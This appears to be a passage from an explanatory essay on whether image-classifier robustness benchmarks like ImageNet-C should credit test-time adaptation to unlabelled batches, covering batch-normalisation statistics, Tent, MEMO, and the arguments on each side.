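# Should robustness benchmarks let models adapt to unlabelled batches of test inputs?

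## What a corruption benchmark scores and how a model adapts to a batch

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "mug" or "tabby cat", to a picture. Classifiers learn from large sets of labelled photographs, most of them clean, and they make more mistakes on pictures that are noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. Researchers call such a change a corruption if it leaves the correct label the same. They measure how well a classifier handles corruptions by counting its errors on a fixed set of corrupted pictures. Researchers disagree about how the classifier may use those pictures before labelling them.

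A camera above a packing line has a smear of grease on its lens, so every picture it takes has the same haze. A classifier trained on clean pictures has to use these hazy ones to sort the parts that pass below. An evaluator can give the classifier one picture at a time and keep its internal numbers as training left them, so that no picture affects the answer for another. Or the evaluator can first run 50 unlabelled pictures from the camera through the classifier, let the software adjust some of those numbers to the haze, and only then count errors. The two error rates can differ by a lot, even though the lens and the parts are the same.

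Non-adaptive evaluation scores a fixed model on each picture alone, while batch-adaptive evaluation lets the model use a batch of unlabelled test pictures. Corruption benchmarks reported only non-adaptive scores until *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) proposed reporting adapted scores alongside them.

### ImageNet-C and its score

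Much of the argument runs through one benchmark, ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built out of ImageNet. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million pictures for training and 50,000 for validation. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the 50,000 validation pictures and ran 15 corruption algorithms over them:

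- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption algorithm runs at five severities, which makes 75 conditions and 3.75 million test images. Four more corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are held out for researchers to tune on. Spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens, is the corruption in the set most like the greasy camera, but it does not count towards the main score.

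All 50,000 pictures in a condition share one corruption at one severity, though the exact pattern can vary. The fog algorithm, for example, generates a new fog cloud for every picture. So any batch drawn from a single condition is uniform, meaning that its inputs all share a corruption.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because a model that has fitted them directly would look more robust than it is against new ones. Their rule concerns training. What a model may do at test time follows from the way they define corruption robustness:

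$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Here x is a clean picture with label y, c is a corruption from the set C, and f is the classifier. The expression is the chance that f labels a corrupted picture correctly, averaged over corruptions. The classifier f takes a single picture as input. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, write the alternative as f(X), where X is a batch of pictures and the output is a label for each. Nearly all of the disagreement is over which of these two functions a benchmark should score.

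The headline number on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick. With E for the error rate at severity s under corruption c:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{model}}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

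The table gives an example of this for one corruption. The error rates are all invented, but the AlexNet row averages 88.6%, the model's real average under Gaussian noise.

| Error rate (%), invented | Sev. 1 | Sev. 2 | Sev. 3 | Sev. 4 | Sev. 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 74 | 83 | 91 | 96 | 99 | 443 |
| Model, fixed | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 90 | 325 |
| Same model, adapted | 34 | 41 | 51 | 63 | 76 | 265 |

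The fixed model's corruption error is 325/443, or 73.4%. After adaptation it is 265/443, or 59.8%. AlexNet's errors are the same in both cases, so the adapted and non-adaptive scores share a denominator and can be compared directly. The mCE is the average of this ratio and fourteen others calculated the same way. Lower is better, and a model worse than AlexNet can score above 100.

An mCE is easy to misread as an error rate. ResNet-50, the standard mid-sized network in this literature, has an mCE of 76.7 without adaptation, but Schneider and colleagues report that it labels 39.2% of the corrupted pictures correctly, an error rate of 60.8%. Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives some corruptions more weight than others. AlexNet gets 92.3% of impulse-noise pictures wrong but only 56.5% of brightness pictures, so a one-point drop in a model's error lowers its corruption error by 1.8 points on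 brightness and 1.1 on impulse noise. Some papers skip the division and report plain average error on ImageNet-C, so their figures cannot be compared with mCE.

### Covariate shift and batch normalisation

The greasy lens changes the pictures and leaves the parts alone. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. In symbols, with s for the source (training) data and t for the target (test) data,

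$$p_s(x)\neq p_t(x),\qquad p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x)$$

The proportions of the labels can also change, which Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) call label shift in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. Their example is a medical classifier trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients and then used in a region where disease is common. ImageNet-C keeps the labels and their proportions and alters only the pictures. The equality on the right is still somewhat idealised, because at the highest severities a picture may hold too little information for anyone to recover its label.

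Why should haze hurt a classifier so much? A good part of the answer lies in one type of layer. A convolutional network passes a picture through a long series of layers, and each layer outputs a stack of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that record how strongly some visual feature, an edge or a texture, appears at each position. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that keeps those numbers on a standard scale, because networks train faster that way. During training, batch normalisation (BN) works on one channel at a time:

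1. It gathers the channel's values from every picture in the current small batch and every position in the grid.
2. It computes their mean μ and variance σ².
3. It subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation, so that the channel now has mean 0 and variance 1.
4. It multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds a shift β. The network learns both, so it can restore a different scale where that helps.

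$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad y=\gamma\hat{x}+\beta$$

The ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

During training, a network's output for one picture depends on the other pictures in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the finished model's output "to depend only on the input, deterministically". So the finished network stores one mean and one variance per channel, estimated over the training data, and normalises every later picture with them. Each normalisation layer is then a fixed linear function, and a picture gets the same label whatever other pictures are in the batch.

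Those stored numbers describe clean photographs. Haze flattens contrast, so a channel that responds to sharp edges will tend to produce smaller values with less spread. Subtracting the old mean and dividing by the old standard deviation then no longer gives the channel mean 0 and variance 1, so the next layer receives inputs on a scale it did not get in training. Nado and colleagues recorded this in a small network on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a ten-class set of tiny pictures. Under corruption, the internal values moved outside their training range, and predictions got worse as the gap widened. Schneider and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNet-50, where the error rate tended to be higher when the clean and corrupted statistics were further apart.

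The misfit also builds up from layer to layer, so correcting the statistics in the last BN layer alone cannot undo it. When Nado and colleagues tried this, the network did worse than with no correction.

(A point of vocabulary: Ioffe and Szegedy wrote of "internal covariate shift", by which they meant the drift of a layer's inputs while the network is still learning. The covariate shift at issue here happens after training, between clean pictures and corrupted ones.)

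### Replacing the statistics

BN adaptation replaces the stored means and variances, which may be wrong for the hazy pictures, with new ones computed from those pictures. It needs no labels or gradient steps. In common software, it means leaving the BN layers in training mode while the rest of the network runs in test mode. One pass is enough to compute the new statistics layer by layer, because each layer computes its own from values that the earlier layers have already corrected.

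A small batch gives poor estimates, though. Eight pictures may happen to contain five dogs, and the channel averages would then reflect the dogs as well as the haze. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend the old statistics with the new:

$$w=\frac{n}{N+n},\qquad \mu_{\text{mix}}=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{mix}}=(1-w)\,\sigma^2_s+w\,\sigma^2_t$$

Here w is the weight of the test statistics and n is the number of test pictures in the batch. N, called the pseudo sample size, sets how much weight the training statistics keep, as if N training pictures had joined the batch. The layer uses only the test statistics when N = 0, and approaches the fixed network, which uses only the training statistics, as N grows without limit.

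For example, one channel might have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training data, but a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25 on the hazy pictures. With N = 16 and n = 8, the training statistics get a weight of two thirds and the test statistics one third. The mixed mean is (2/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 2) ≈ 0.67, and the mixed variance is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0.25) = 0.75. One position in one hazy picture might give the value 2, which is average for such pictures.

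| Statistics in use | Mean | Variance | A value of 2 becomes | A value of 2.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only (no adaptation) | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Mixed, N = 16, n = 8 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.54 | 2.12 |
| Test only (N = 0) | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |

Without adaptation, the next layer receives 2.0 for an average test value, as if it were two standard deviations above normal. With test statistics alone, it receives the correct value, 0. Mixing corrects only part of this error. The last column shows a value one test-time standard deviation above the average. Without adaptation, the gap between the two values is 0.5 instead of the correct 1, which shrinks differences that the next layer needs to tell objects apart.

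The rule averages the two variance estimates without pooling any pictures, so the phrase "pseudo sample size" is slightly misleading. If 16 clean pictures and 8 hazy ones really shared a batch, the variance in this channel would be 1.64, because it would also include the distance between the two groups' means, which the rule ignores.

In this invented channel, the compromise seems worse than using the batch mean alone, because the mean has moved so far that even a rough estimate from eight pictures is better than the old value. Real networks have thousands of channels, and presumably many of them move much less. In those channels, the noise in a small batch can do more harm than the old statistics. With batches of 8, Schneider and colleagues measured an mCE for ResNet-50 of 71.6 at N = 1, 65.0 at N = 32 and 72.0 at N = 256. They suggest an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32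 pictures, and N = 0 for batches of a hundred or more.

BN adaptation can only correct changes in a channel's mean and variance. If haze wipes out the feature that separates a bolt from a screw, rescaling the channel will not bring it back. The method also adjusts for shifts that corruption didn't cause. A batch of only dogs shifts the channel averages, just as grease does, and BN adaptation would adjust for both. Schneider and colleagues therefore tell users to shuffle the test set before adapting, so that each batch contains a mixture of classes.

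### Adapting by gradient steps

BN adaptation belongs to a wider family, test-time adaptation (TTA), which covers any method that changes a trained model during use with unlabelled test inputs only. Many of its members go further than new means and variances and update some of the network's learned parameters by gradient descent, the procedure that trained the network in the first place. Gradient descent needs a quantity to reduce. In training that quantity measures disagreement with the labels, and at test time there are no labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the entropy of the network's own predictions instead:

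$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Entropy is high when the network spreads its bets and low when it is confident. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over three classes have an entropy of 1.03, and 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. For each batch, Tent recomputes the BN means and variances from the test pictures, makes its predictions, and measures their entropy. It then nudges γ and β, the scale and shift of every BN channel, in the direction that lowers the entropy. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and everything else stays as it was. The predictions for the current batch have already gone out by then, so the nudge helps only the next batch, unless the user runs the same pictures through again.

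Wang and colleagues give two observations from CIFAR-100-C, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10-C, as reasons to expect that making a network more confident will reduce its errors. The network's confident predictions were more often right than its less confident ones, and stronger corruption raised both entropy and error. With a single picture, the objective can be met uselessly by putting all the probability on whichever class already leads. Tent avoids this by using the same γ and β for every picture in the batch. Greater confidence can still come with more errors. When they adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. The network was mostly wrong to begin with, so most of the guesses it could become more confident about were wrong.

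Methods also differ in what they keep from one batch to the next. Suppose the 50 hazy pictures arrive in five batches of ten. Under episodic adaptation, the model adapts to each batch, labels it, and then returns to its original trained state. Under online adaptation, the model keeps its changes, so it reaches the third batch already altered by the first two, and the order of the pictures matters. Under whole-set adaptation, the model goes through all 50 pictures, perhaps several times, before labelling any. This gives it the most information, but the part in the first picture has to wait until the fiftieth picture has arrived. Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, sort 13 methods along these lines and call the categories batch, online and domain adaptation.

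On ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues define partial adaptation as adapting to batches of 8 pictures, each handled episodically, and full adaptation as adapting to all 50,000 pictures from one condition. Tent in its usual form is partly episodic, because it computes new means and variances for every batch, and partly online, because it carries γ and β forward. BN adaptation can also run online if the network keeps a running average of the statistics as pictures come in. Schneider and colleagues found that this closely matched full adaptation even when the pictures arrived one at a time.

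With online methods, researchers must also choose whether to reset the model when the corruption changes. In the continual setting that Maharana and colleagues survey, the model moves from one corruption to the next without being reset or told of the change. The usual version of that test on ImageNet-C uses 5,000 pictures per corruption instead of 50,000. Yu and colleagues use only the highest severity. Results reported as "ImageNet-C accuracy after adaptation" can therefore come from rather different experiments.

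### What the model adapts to

"Letting the model see the test data" can describe practices that have little in common, and the camera helps to keep them apart.

In the scheme that Schneider and colleagues proposed, the classifier adjusts to the statistics of a batch of pictures, such as hazy ones, and is then scored on its labels for those same pictures. It never receives a correct label, but its answer for one picture now depends on the others in the batch. In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, Wu and Johnson (2021) state formally that when a BN layer normalises by batch, running two batches together gives a different output from running each alone and joining the results.

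The factory could instead collect 50 unlabelled pictures on Monday, compute new statistics from them, freeze those statistics, and score Tuesday's pictures one by one, so that the scored pictures play no part in the adaptation. Wu and Johnson ran an experiment of this kind on three ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity. For each corruption, they recomputed a ResNet-50's BN statistics from 1,000 corrupted pictures and measured error on the rest.

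| Corruption | Error with clean statistics | Error with statistics from 1,000 corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4% | 52.5% |
| Contrast | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| JPEG compression | 40.4% | 36.7% |

Nado and colleagues instead stored the statistics from the first batch of 500 pictures in each condition and reused them for every later batch. Performance was only marginally worse than with fresh statistics for each batch. Together, the two experiments suggest that most of the accuracy gain from BN adaptation comes from measuring how a corruption changes the channel averages, and very little from using the particular pictures being labelled. This matters for the debate because a model with stored statistics is again a fixed function of one picture, as Ioffe and Szegedy wanted.

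That model, however, depends on Tuesday's haze matching Monday's. If somebody wipes the lens overnight, the frozen statistics are wrong in the opposite direction. In a similar case, Wu and Johnson found that using statistics from the contrast corruption raised the network's error on clean ImageNet pictures from 23.4% to 39.7%. Even perfectly matched statistics don't necessarily help when there is no corruption to correct. Recomputing them from the clean validation pictures themselves raised the error slightly, to 23.8%.

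Training on labels differs from BN adaptation. An inspector could label the 50 pictures by hand, and the factory could fine-tune the classifier on them. The classifier would then learn which hazy shape is a bolt, whereas BN adaptation adjusts it only for how bright or flat hazy pictures are on average. Hendrycks and Dietterich warned against training with labels on the benchmark's own corruptions. Wang and colleagues explain that two related methods also need more than unlabelled test pictures. Standard domain adaptation trains on the original labelled data and the new unlabelled data together, so the user must still have the original data. Test-time training changes how the network is trained from the start, by adding a side task (such as guessing how far a picture has been rotated) that it can keep training on later without labels.

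Labels can still influence BN adaptation through settings such as N. The natural way to choose N is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest error, which takes labelled pictures. Schneider and colleagues chose N on the four hold-out corruptions, so they didn't use the labels of the 15 test corruptions to do so.

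## The case for reporting adapted scores

Schneider and colleagues argue that the usual ImageNet-C score makes many classifiers look less robust than they could be in use. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many deployed systems meet the same corruption over and over.
2. The corrupted pictures reach the system anyway, without labels.
3. The system is free to adjust itself to them.
4. Adjusting makes it more accurate.

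Where all four hold, a score measured without adaptation understates the robustness the system's owner could get. Schneider and colleagues measured ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C at 39.2% without adaptation and 50.7% with full adaptation. A factory that chose its software by the first number would underestimate the network's achievable accuracy by 11.5 percentage points.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since a classifier has to receive a picture to label it. Experiments can test the fourth. The first and third are claims about how people use classifiers, and here Schneider and colleagues write only that current evaluations underestimate performance in "many (but not all)" real scenarios. That qualified claim is worth defending, but elsewhere they go further and recommend BN adaptation whenever a vision system may receive unfamiliar inputs. Their own results don't support that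 recommendation, because adaptation made one very heavily pretrained network slightly worse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) likewise separates the conditions on CIFAR-10-C where adaptation helps from those where it lowers accuracy.

The authors also told their reviewers at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that BN adaptation can correct only systematic shifts, meaning shifts that many inputs share. When they tested this by shuffling the ImageNet-C corruptions and severities together, adaptation reduced error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The case for reporting adapted scores therefore depends on finding settings where a corruption persists.

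### Scanners, factory cameras and storms

Schneider and colleagues name three such places. They don't say how long each corruption lasts or who would collect the pictures, so the answers below are inferences from the settings.

The first case, a hospital, seems the easiest of the three to defend. X-rays and histology slides (thin slices of stained tissue) look different when they come from a different machine. *UWarp* (2025) lists staining protocol, scanning resolution and imaging hardware among the causes, and *HASD* (Schüffler, 2025) describes the shift in pathology images as heavily dependent on conditions at each centre. The scanner and staining recipe presumably stay the same for months or years, so the hospital laboratory could collect the batch from images it already stores, before the classifier labels its first new slide. Even one slide, cut into small patches, would supply many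 images with the same stain, although they would all show one patient's tissue and might contain an uneven mix of classes.

In a factory, dirt builds up on the camera or the lighting changes. The dirt stays until somebody cleans the lens, and a new lamp may stay for years, so the plant operator could gather pictures straight from the production line. As the dirt thickens, though, statistics from earlier pictures slowly go out of date. Schneider and colleagues suggest keeping a running average and tuning how quickly old pictures lose weight in it.

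The third place is a car in a sandstorm or hailstorm. The weather may last minutes or hours, and only the car itself can collect images in time to use them. Benz, Zhang and colleagues made the same argument at about the same time in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), reasoning that weather changes from day to day but tends to hold over shorter periods, so a car can capture a few unlabelled images after a change. When they recomputed BN statistics from 32 images per condition, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%.

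A camera that takes 30 frames a second would collect 32 frames in about one second, but they would show nearly the same stretch of road. Benz and colleagues drew their 32 images at random from a large set of unrelated photographs. To get statistics as good, a car would probably have to collect its frames over a longer drive, and until then it would be driving through the storm with its old statistics.

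The persistent condition can also be a person. *Be Like Water* (Kaku, Mohan and colleagues, 2020) classified movements from motion-sensor data, using one dataset of 32 stroke patients and another of eight surgeons. Each patient moves distinctively, and the clinic usually knows whose data it has, so it can easily form a batch from one patient. Computing statistics separately for each patient raised accuracy on the stroke data from 48.3% to 61.6%, but doing the same for each surgeon lowered accuracy on the surgeons' data from 67.2% to 65.5%. So the fourth premise can fail even where the first clearly holds, and adapting to a known, shared condition doesn't guarantee a gain.

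These papers describe plausible scenarios, such as a dirty lens or a sandstorm, but include no recordings to show how long such conditions last. Their image experiments use artificial corruptions. One reviewer of Schneider and colleagues complained that the method mainly exposed a peculiarity of ImageNet-C. After reading the reply, the reviewer raised the score from 4 to 6 but remained unconvinced that such shifts are the most common or important ones in reality, while granting that it is hard to say which shifts are.

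### Batches that servers already make

Nado and colleagues base their argument on computer hardware. Graphics processors and similar chips are most efficient when they process hundreds or thousands of inputs at once, so a service that receives thousands of requests a second groups them before it runs the model. For a few milliseconds the server holds a batch of unlabelled inputs, and Nado and colleagues propose adapting the model to that batch. Because the service already groups requests, nobody has to wait for the batch or store it. The paper's examples are large-scale image recognition and predicting which advertisements people will click.

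A few milliseconds is too short for retraining, so the argument supports quick corrections such as recomputing BN statistics, but gives little support to methods that go through the whole test set several times.

They formalise the setting as follows. For a batch X of t inputs and a model f with parameters θ, the loss is the sum of the losses on the individual inputs, and the aim is to make the expected sum small:

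$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim q(x,y)^t}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ell(y_i,\hat y_i)\right],\qquad \hat y=f_\theta(X),\qquad q(x,y)^t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}q(x_i,y_i)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one input, and q is the unknown distribution of test inputs and their labels, which may differ from the training distribution. Because the loss is a plain sum, an evaluator can average it over test inputs as usual, so existing evaluation code needs little change.

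The assumption about uniform batches enters through q. Every factor of the product contains the same q, so all t inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. On ImageNet-C, the evaluator also sets q to a single corruption at a single severity, which the formula doesn't require. A server that pools hazy pictures from one phone with dark pictures from another is still drawing from one distribution, a mixture of the two, so the equation holds, but BN adaptation is no longer a good solution to it.

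Suppose a channel has mean 2 on hazy pictures and −2 on dark ones, with variance 0.25 on each (these numbers are invented). An even mixture has mean 0 and variance 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. Normalising with those statistics puts an average hazy picture at 0.97 and an average dark one at −0.97, when both should be at 0. Two hazy values that start 0.5 apart end up 0.24 apart, when they should be 1 apart. They would have stayed 0.5 apart if the network had kept training statistics of mean 0 and variance 1.

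Nado and colleagues partly answer this by noting that companies often run copies of a model around the world, and each copy sees local data. That makes the pictures in a batch more alike in some respects, such as language or season, but they can still come from many different cameras. The server argument shows that batches exist, but not that the pictures in them share a corruption. When a public service pools strangers' photographs, the pictures may well not share one.

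### Three scores for each model

Schneider and colleagues propose three ImageNet-C scores, which differ only in n, the number of pictures the model may use at once:

| Score | n | Batches per condition | ResNet-50 mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc (no adaptation) | 1 | 50,000 | 76.7 |
| Partial adaptation | 8 | 6,250 | 65.0 |
| Full adaptation | 50,000 | 1 | 62.2 |

They "strongly suggest" including the two new scores in all future evaluations on ImageNet-C, and want adapted results reported in other tests of unfamiliar inputs too. This takes little extra work. Another reviewer, who had looked through the submitted code, thought the paper argued well for adapted evaluation and that the scores would be easy to add to existing benchmarks.

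The n = 8 scores are meant to show how well a model does with little data. Full adaptation isn't quite the upper limit on performance. ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 61.6 with batches of 128 and a pseudo sample size N of 128, which gives the training statistics half the weight. That is slightly better than its score with all 50,000 pictures and no training statistics. Schneider and colleagues also didn't apply their definition of full adaptation strictly, since their "full" scores for every model except the plain ResNet-50 come from batches of 4,096.

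Nado and colleagues point out in a footnote that predictions made from one batch depend on each other, so 50,000 of them may give less statistical certainty than 50,000 separate ones. They conjecture that in the worst case, certainty grows with the number of batches rather than the number of pictures. This matters for the third score because full adaptation uses only one batch per condition. The worst case seems unlikely here, since statistics from 50,000 pictures should barely change from one sample to the next, but the partial score is more certain.

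Schneider and colleagues also want adapted scores reported because they think current benchmarks "bias future research efforts". If a leaderboard gives no credit for adapting, researchers who want to climb it will look for better training methods instead, such as adding noise to the training pictures or repainting them in different styles.

They don't measure this effect, but the history is consistent with it. Researchers in domain adaptation, the field that moves models from one kind of data to another, had been recomputing BN statistics for years, but Schneider and colleagues knew of no published results for such methods on the popular corruption benchmarks. Then in 2020 three groups (theirs, Nado's and Benz's) tried it on ImageNet-C at about the same time, and all found large gains from changing a few lines of code. A scoring rule that gave no credit for such an easy improvement is a reasonable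 explanation for why it went unused for an oddly long time. Another is that researchers in the two fields seldom read each other's work, and ImageNet-C dates only from 2019.

An adapted score would also give researchers who compete on it a reason to build methods for large uniform batches, whether or not users have such batches. Some researchers have since noticed this. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) calls a batch with one shared shift and well-shuffled classes the "mild" scenario. It describes its "wild" scenario, which covers single images, mixed shifts and changing class proportions, as more realistic.

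### When there is no batch yet

Some systems have to answer before any batch exists. *REALM* (2023) gives the example of a person who photographs something on a rainy day and expects a phone app to name it at once. The app can't wait for more pictures, and it may never get enough to form a batch.

Schneider and colleagues reply with an experiment in which ResNet-50 adapts to one picture at a time. Its mCE fell from 76.7 to 71.4. One picture can give usable statistics because a channel has a value at every position in its grid: 12,544 values in the first layer of a ResNet-50, though only 49 in the last ones. Neighbouring values are similar, and all of them reflect whatever the picture happens to show, so the estimate is still rough. The network must lean heavily on its training statistics, as the results for different values of N make clear:

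| N | Weight of the picture's own statistics | ResNet-50 mCE, one picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 117.8 |
| 4 | 20% | 81.1 |
| 8 | 11% | 72.8 |
| 16 | 5.9% | 71.4 |
| 32 | 3.0% | 72.7 |
| 128 | 0.8% | 75.4 |
| No adaptation | 0% | 76.7 |

When N is 4 or below, adapting the network to a single image works less well than not adapting it. Khurana, Paul and colleagues (2021), in *SITA*, object that the best weight may differ from image to image, and that a system in use has no labelled examples with which to find it. The objection has some merit, but every N from 8 to 128 gave an improvement, so a rough choice would have been enough.

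The same correction also helped a ResNet-50 whose training had already made it much more robust. In *MEMO*, Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) applied it with N = 16, and the model's mCE fell from 53.6 to 51.3. But not every adaptation method helps. In a test in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), which used single pictures at medium severity, a ResNet-50 got 39.7% right without adaptation. With Tent, which adapts by making the network more confident, it got 0.2%, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Tent has to take all its BN statistics from one picture, and any mistake carries over to the next.

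The single-image result only partly answers the objection. It shows that a system can gain something from adapting without waiting, but not that such a system can reach the scores in the partial or full column. Adapting to one picture gives 5.3 of the 14.5 points that full adaptation gives, a little over a third, while adapting to eight gives 11.7.

Adapting to single pictures also weakens the case for batch scores in one respect. A network that adapts episodically to one picture gives an answer that depends only on that picture, which is all the n = 1 rule requires, so both 76.7 and 71.4 are legitimate scores for a model that sees one picture at a time. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their method, MEMO, which they call a drop-in replacement for ordinary prediction. MEMO creates altered copies of a picture, takes one gradient step to make the network's average prediction over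 them more confident, and then labels the original. On a small robust vision transformer, a newer type of network, MEMO lowered mCE from 49.4 to 40.6, while BN adaptation with 256 pictures lowered it only to 44.3. So part of the robustness gained by adapting is available without a batch, and a benchmark could credit it without changing its rules.

A system with a continuously running camera can classify each picture immediately and still store earlier ones, which is a better reply than the single-image result. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (2022) describes a buffer in which each new picture replaces the oldest. With 32 pictures in the buffer, the error of the paper's two methods on ImageNet-C was within 0.3 percentage points of their error with ordinary batches.

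In *The Norm Must Go On*, Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021) considered cars driving in worsening weather and doubted that large batches would be available on the road. Their method uses each incoming frame to move the model's stored means and variances part of the way towards that frame's own. These steps start large and shrink towards a fixed minimum. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the method cut a small ResNet's error from 49.2% to 26.8% using less than 1% of the test images. Recomputing the means and variances from the entire test set gave an error of 32.9%.

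Both methods still need the corruption to last, because the first hazy picture gets little help and the benefit grows as more arrive. The n = 8 score, however, is calculated as if all eight pictures were available from the start. The first few pictures hardly matter over a shift at the factory, but the person with the phone may take only one and so get little help.

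## The case for scoring each input on its own

ImageNet-C was designed for cases like the phone user's single photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe it as a test of how well a "pre-existing network" performs on corruptions it has not encountered before. They compare such networks with people, who easily handle a new Instagram filter.

Nobody seems to have set out the whole case against adapted scores in one place. Its parts come from the ImageNet-C paper, reviewers and, above all, domain generalisation, a field where researchers train a model on several kinds of data and test it on a kind it has not seen.

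### One function for every corruption

In Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness, the same classifier f has to face every corruption c. Adaptation changes the quantity being measured:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x))=y)\big]\quad\longrightarrow\quad\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\mathbb{P}(f_c(c(x))=y)\big]$$

Here f_c is the network after it has adapted to corruption c. ImageNet-C has 75 conditions, so under full adaptation the benchmark scores 75 networks that share learned weights but have different BN statistics. Each network is scored only on its own condition, and some would do badly on the others, since statistics that suit one corruption can harm accuracy on clean pictures.

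An adapted score therefore depends on the network, the procedure and the test stream, and changing any of them can change the score. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its means and variances within each picture and so never needs a batch. Its mCE was 72.4. The ordinary ResNet-50, with batch normalisation, scored 76.7 when fixed and 62.2 when adapted. But when the corruptions were shuffled together, the group-normalised network made fewer errors than the adapted one (57.3% against 60.9%). Under adaptation, then, which of the two networks is more robust depends on the test stream.

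One reply is that a factory buys a working system that includes the adaptation procedure, so the stream of test inputs is a test condition like any other. Non-adaptive scores also depend on how the benchmark is designed. Schneider and colleagues note that mean corruption error (mCE) is only one possible way of averaging over corruptions.

A fixed function can also adjust its input. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried a preprocessing step that evens out the contrast within each picture. After they fine-tuned ResNet-50 on pictures treated this way, its mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5, which they counted as a gain in robustness. That step adjusts to the test input but uses only one picture at a time, so the objection can't be to adjustment itself, only to the use of other pictures.

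Adapted scores can also help show whether a network's weights still produce useful features on the test inputs. Schneider and colleagues reason that if new statistics restore much of the lost accuracy, the features that the network relies on must have survived the corruption. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, the error rate stayed above 99% after adaptation, which suggests that the features themselves are inadequate for those images. A fixed score can't distinguish between these two kinds of failure, which is a good reason to report an adapted score beside it, but not in place of it.

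### What a sorted batch reveals

Suppose the packing line carries steel and brass washers in equal numbers, under a lamp that is equally likely to be white or yellow. Under the white lamp, steel looks grey and brass looks pale yellow. Under the yellow lamp, steel looks pale yellow and brass looks deep yellow. A pale yellow washer seen on its own is equally likely to be steel or brass, so even the best possible classifier gets only 75% right, made up of all the grey and deep yellow washers and half of the pale yellow ones.

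If the classifier also gets ten more pictures taken under the same lamp, it can work out which lamp is on and label the washer correctly, unless all ten are pale yellow, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. Its accuracy rises to nearly 100%. The extra information comes from whoever grouped the eleven pictures. If each picture had been taken under a randomly chosen lamp, the other ten would not have helped.

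Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, worked out when a batch can help in this way. Let X be the picture, Y its label, E the environment (here the lamp) and S a set of other pictures from the same environment. They prove that S can add information about the label only if two conditions hold:

$$I(E;S\mid X)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;E\mid X)>0$$

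The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, here given X. The left-hand condition requires the batch to reveal something about the environment that the picture alone does not. The right-hand condition requires the environment to matter for the label. Their example is a classifier that diagnoses disease from MRI scans made by different brands of scanner. If the brand is recognisable from the edge of each scan, a batch adds nothing. They found a similar case in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A single picture was enough to identify the style almost perfectly, and a set of pictures brought no benefit.

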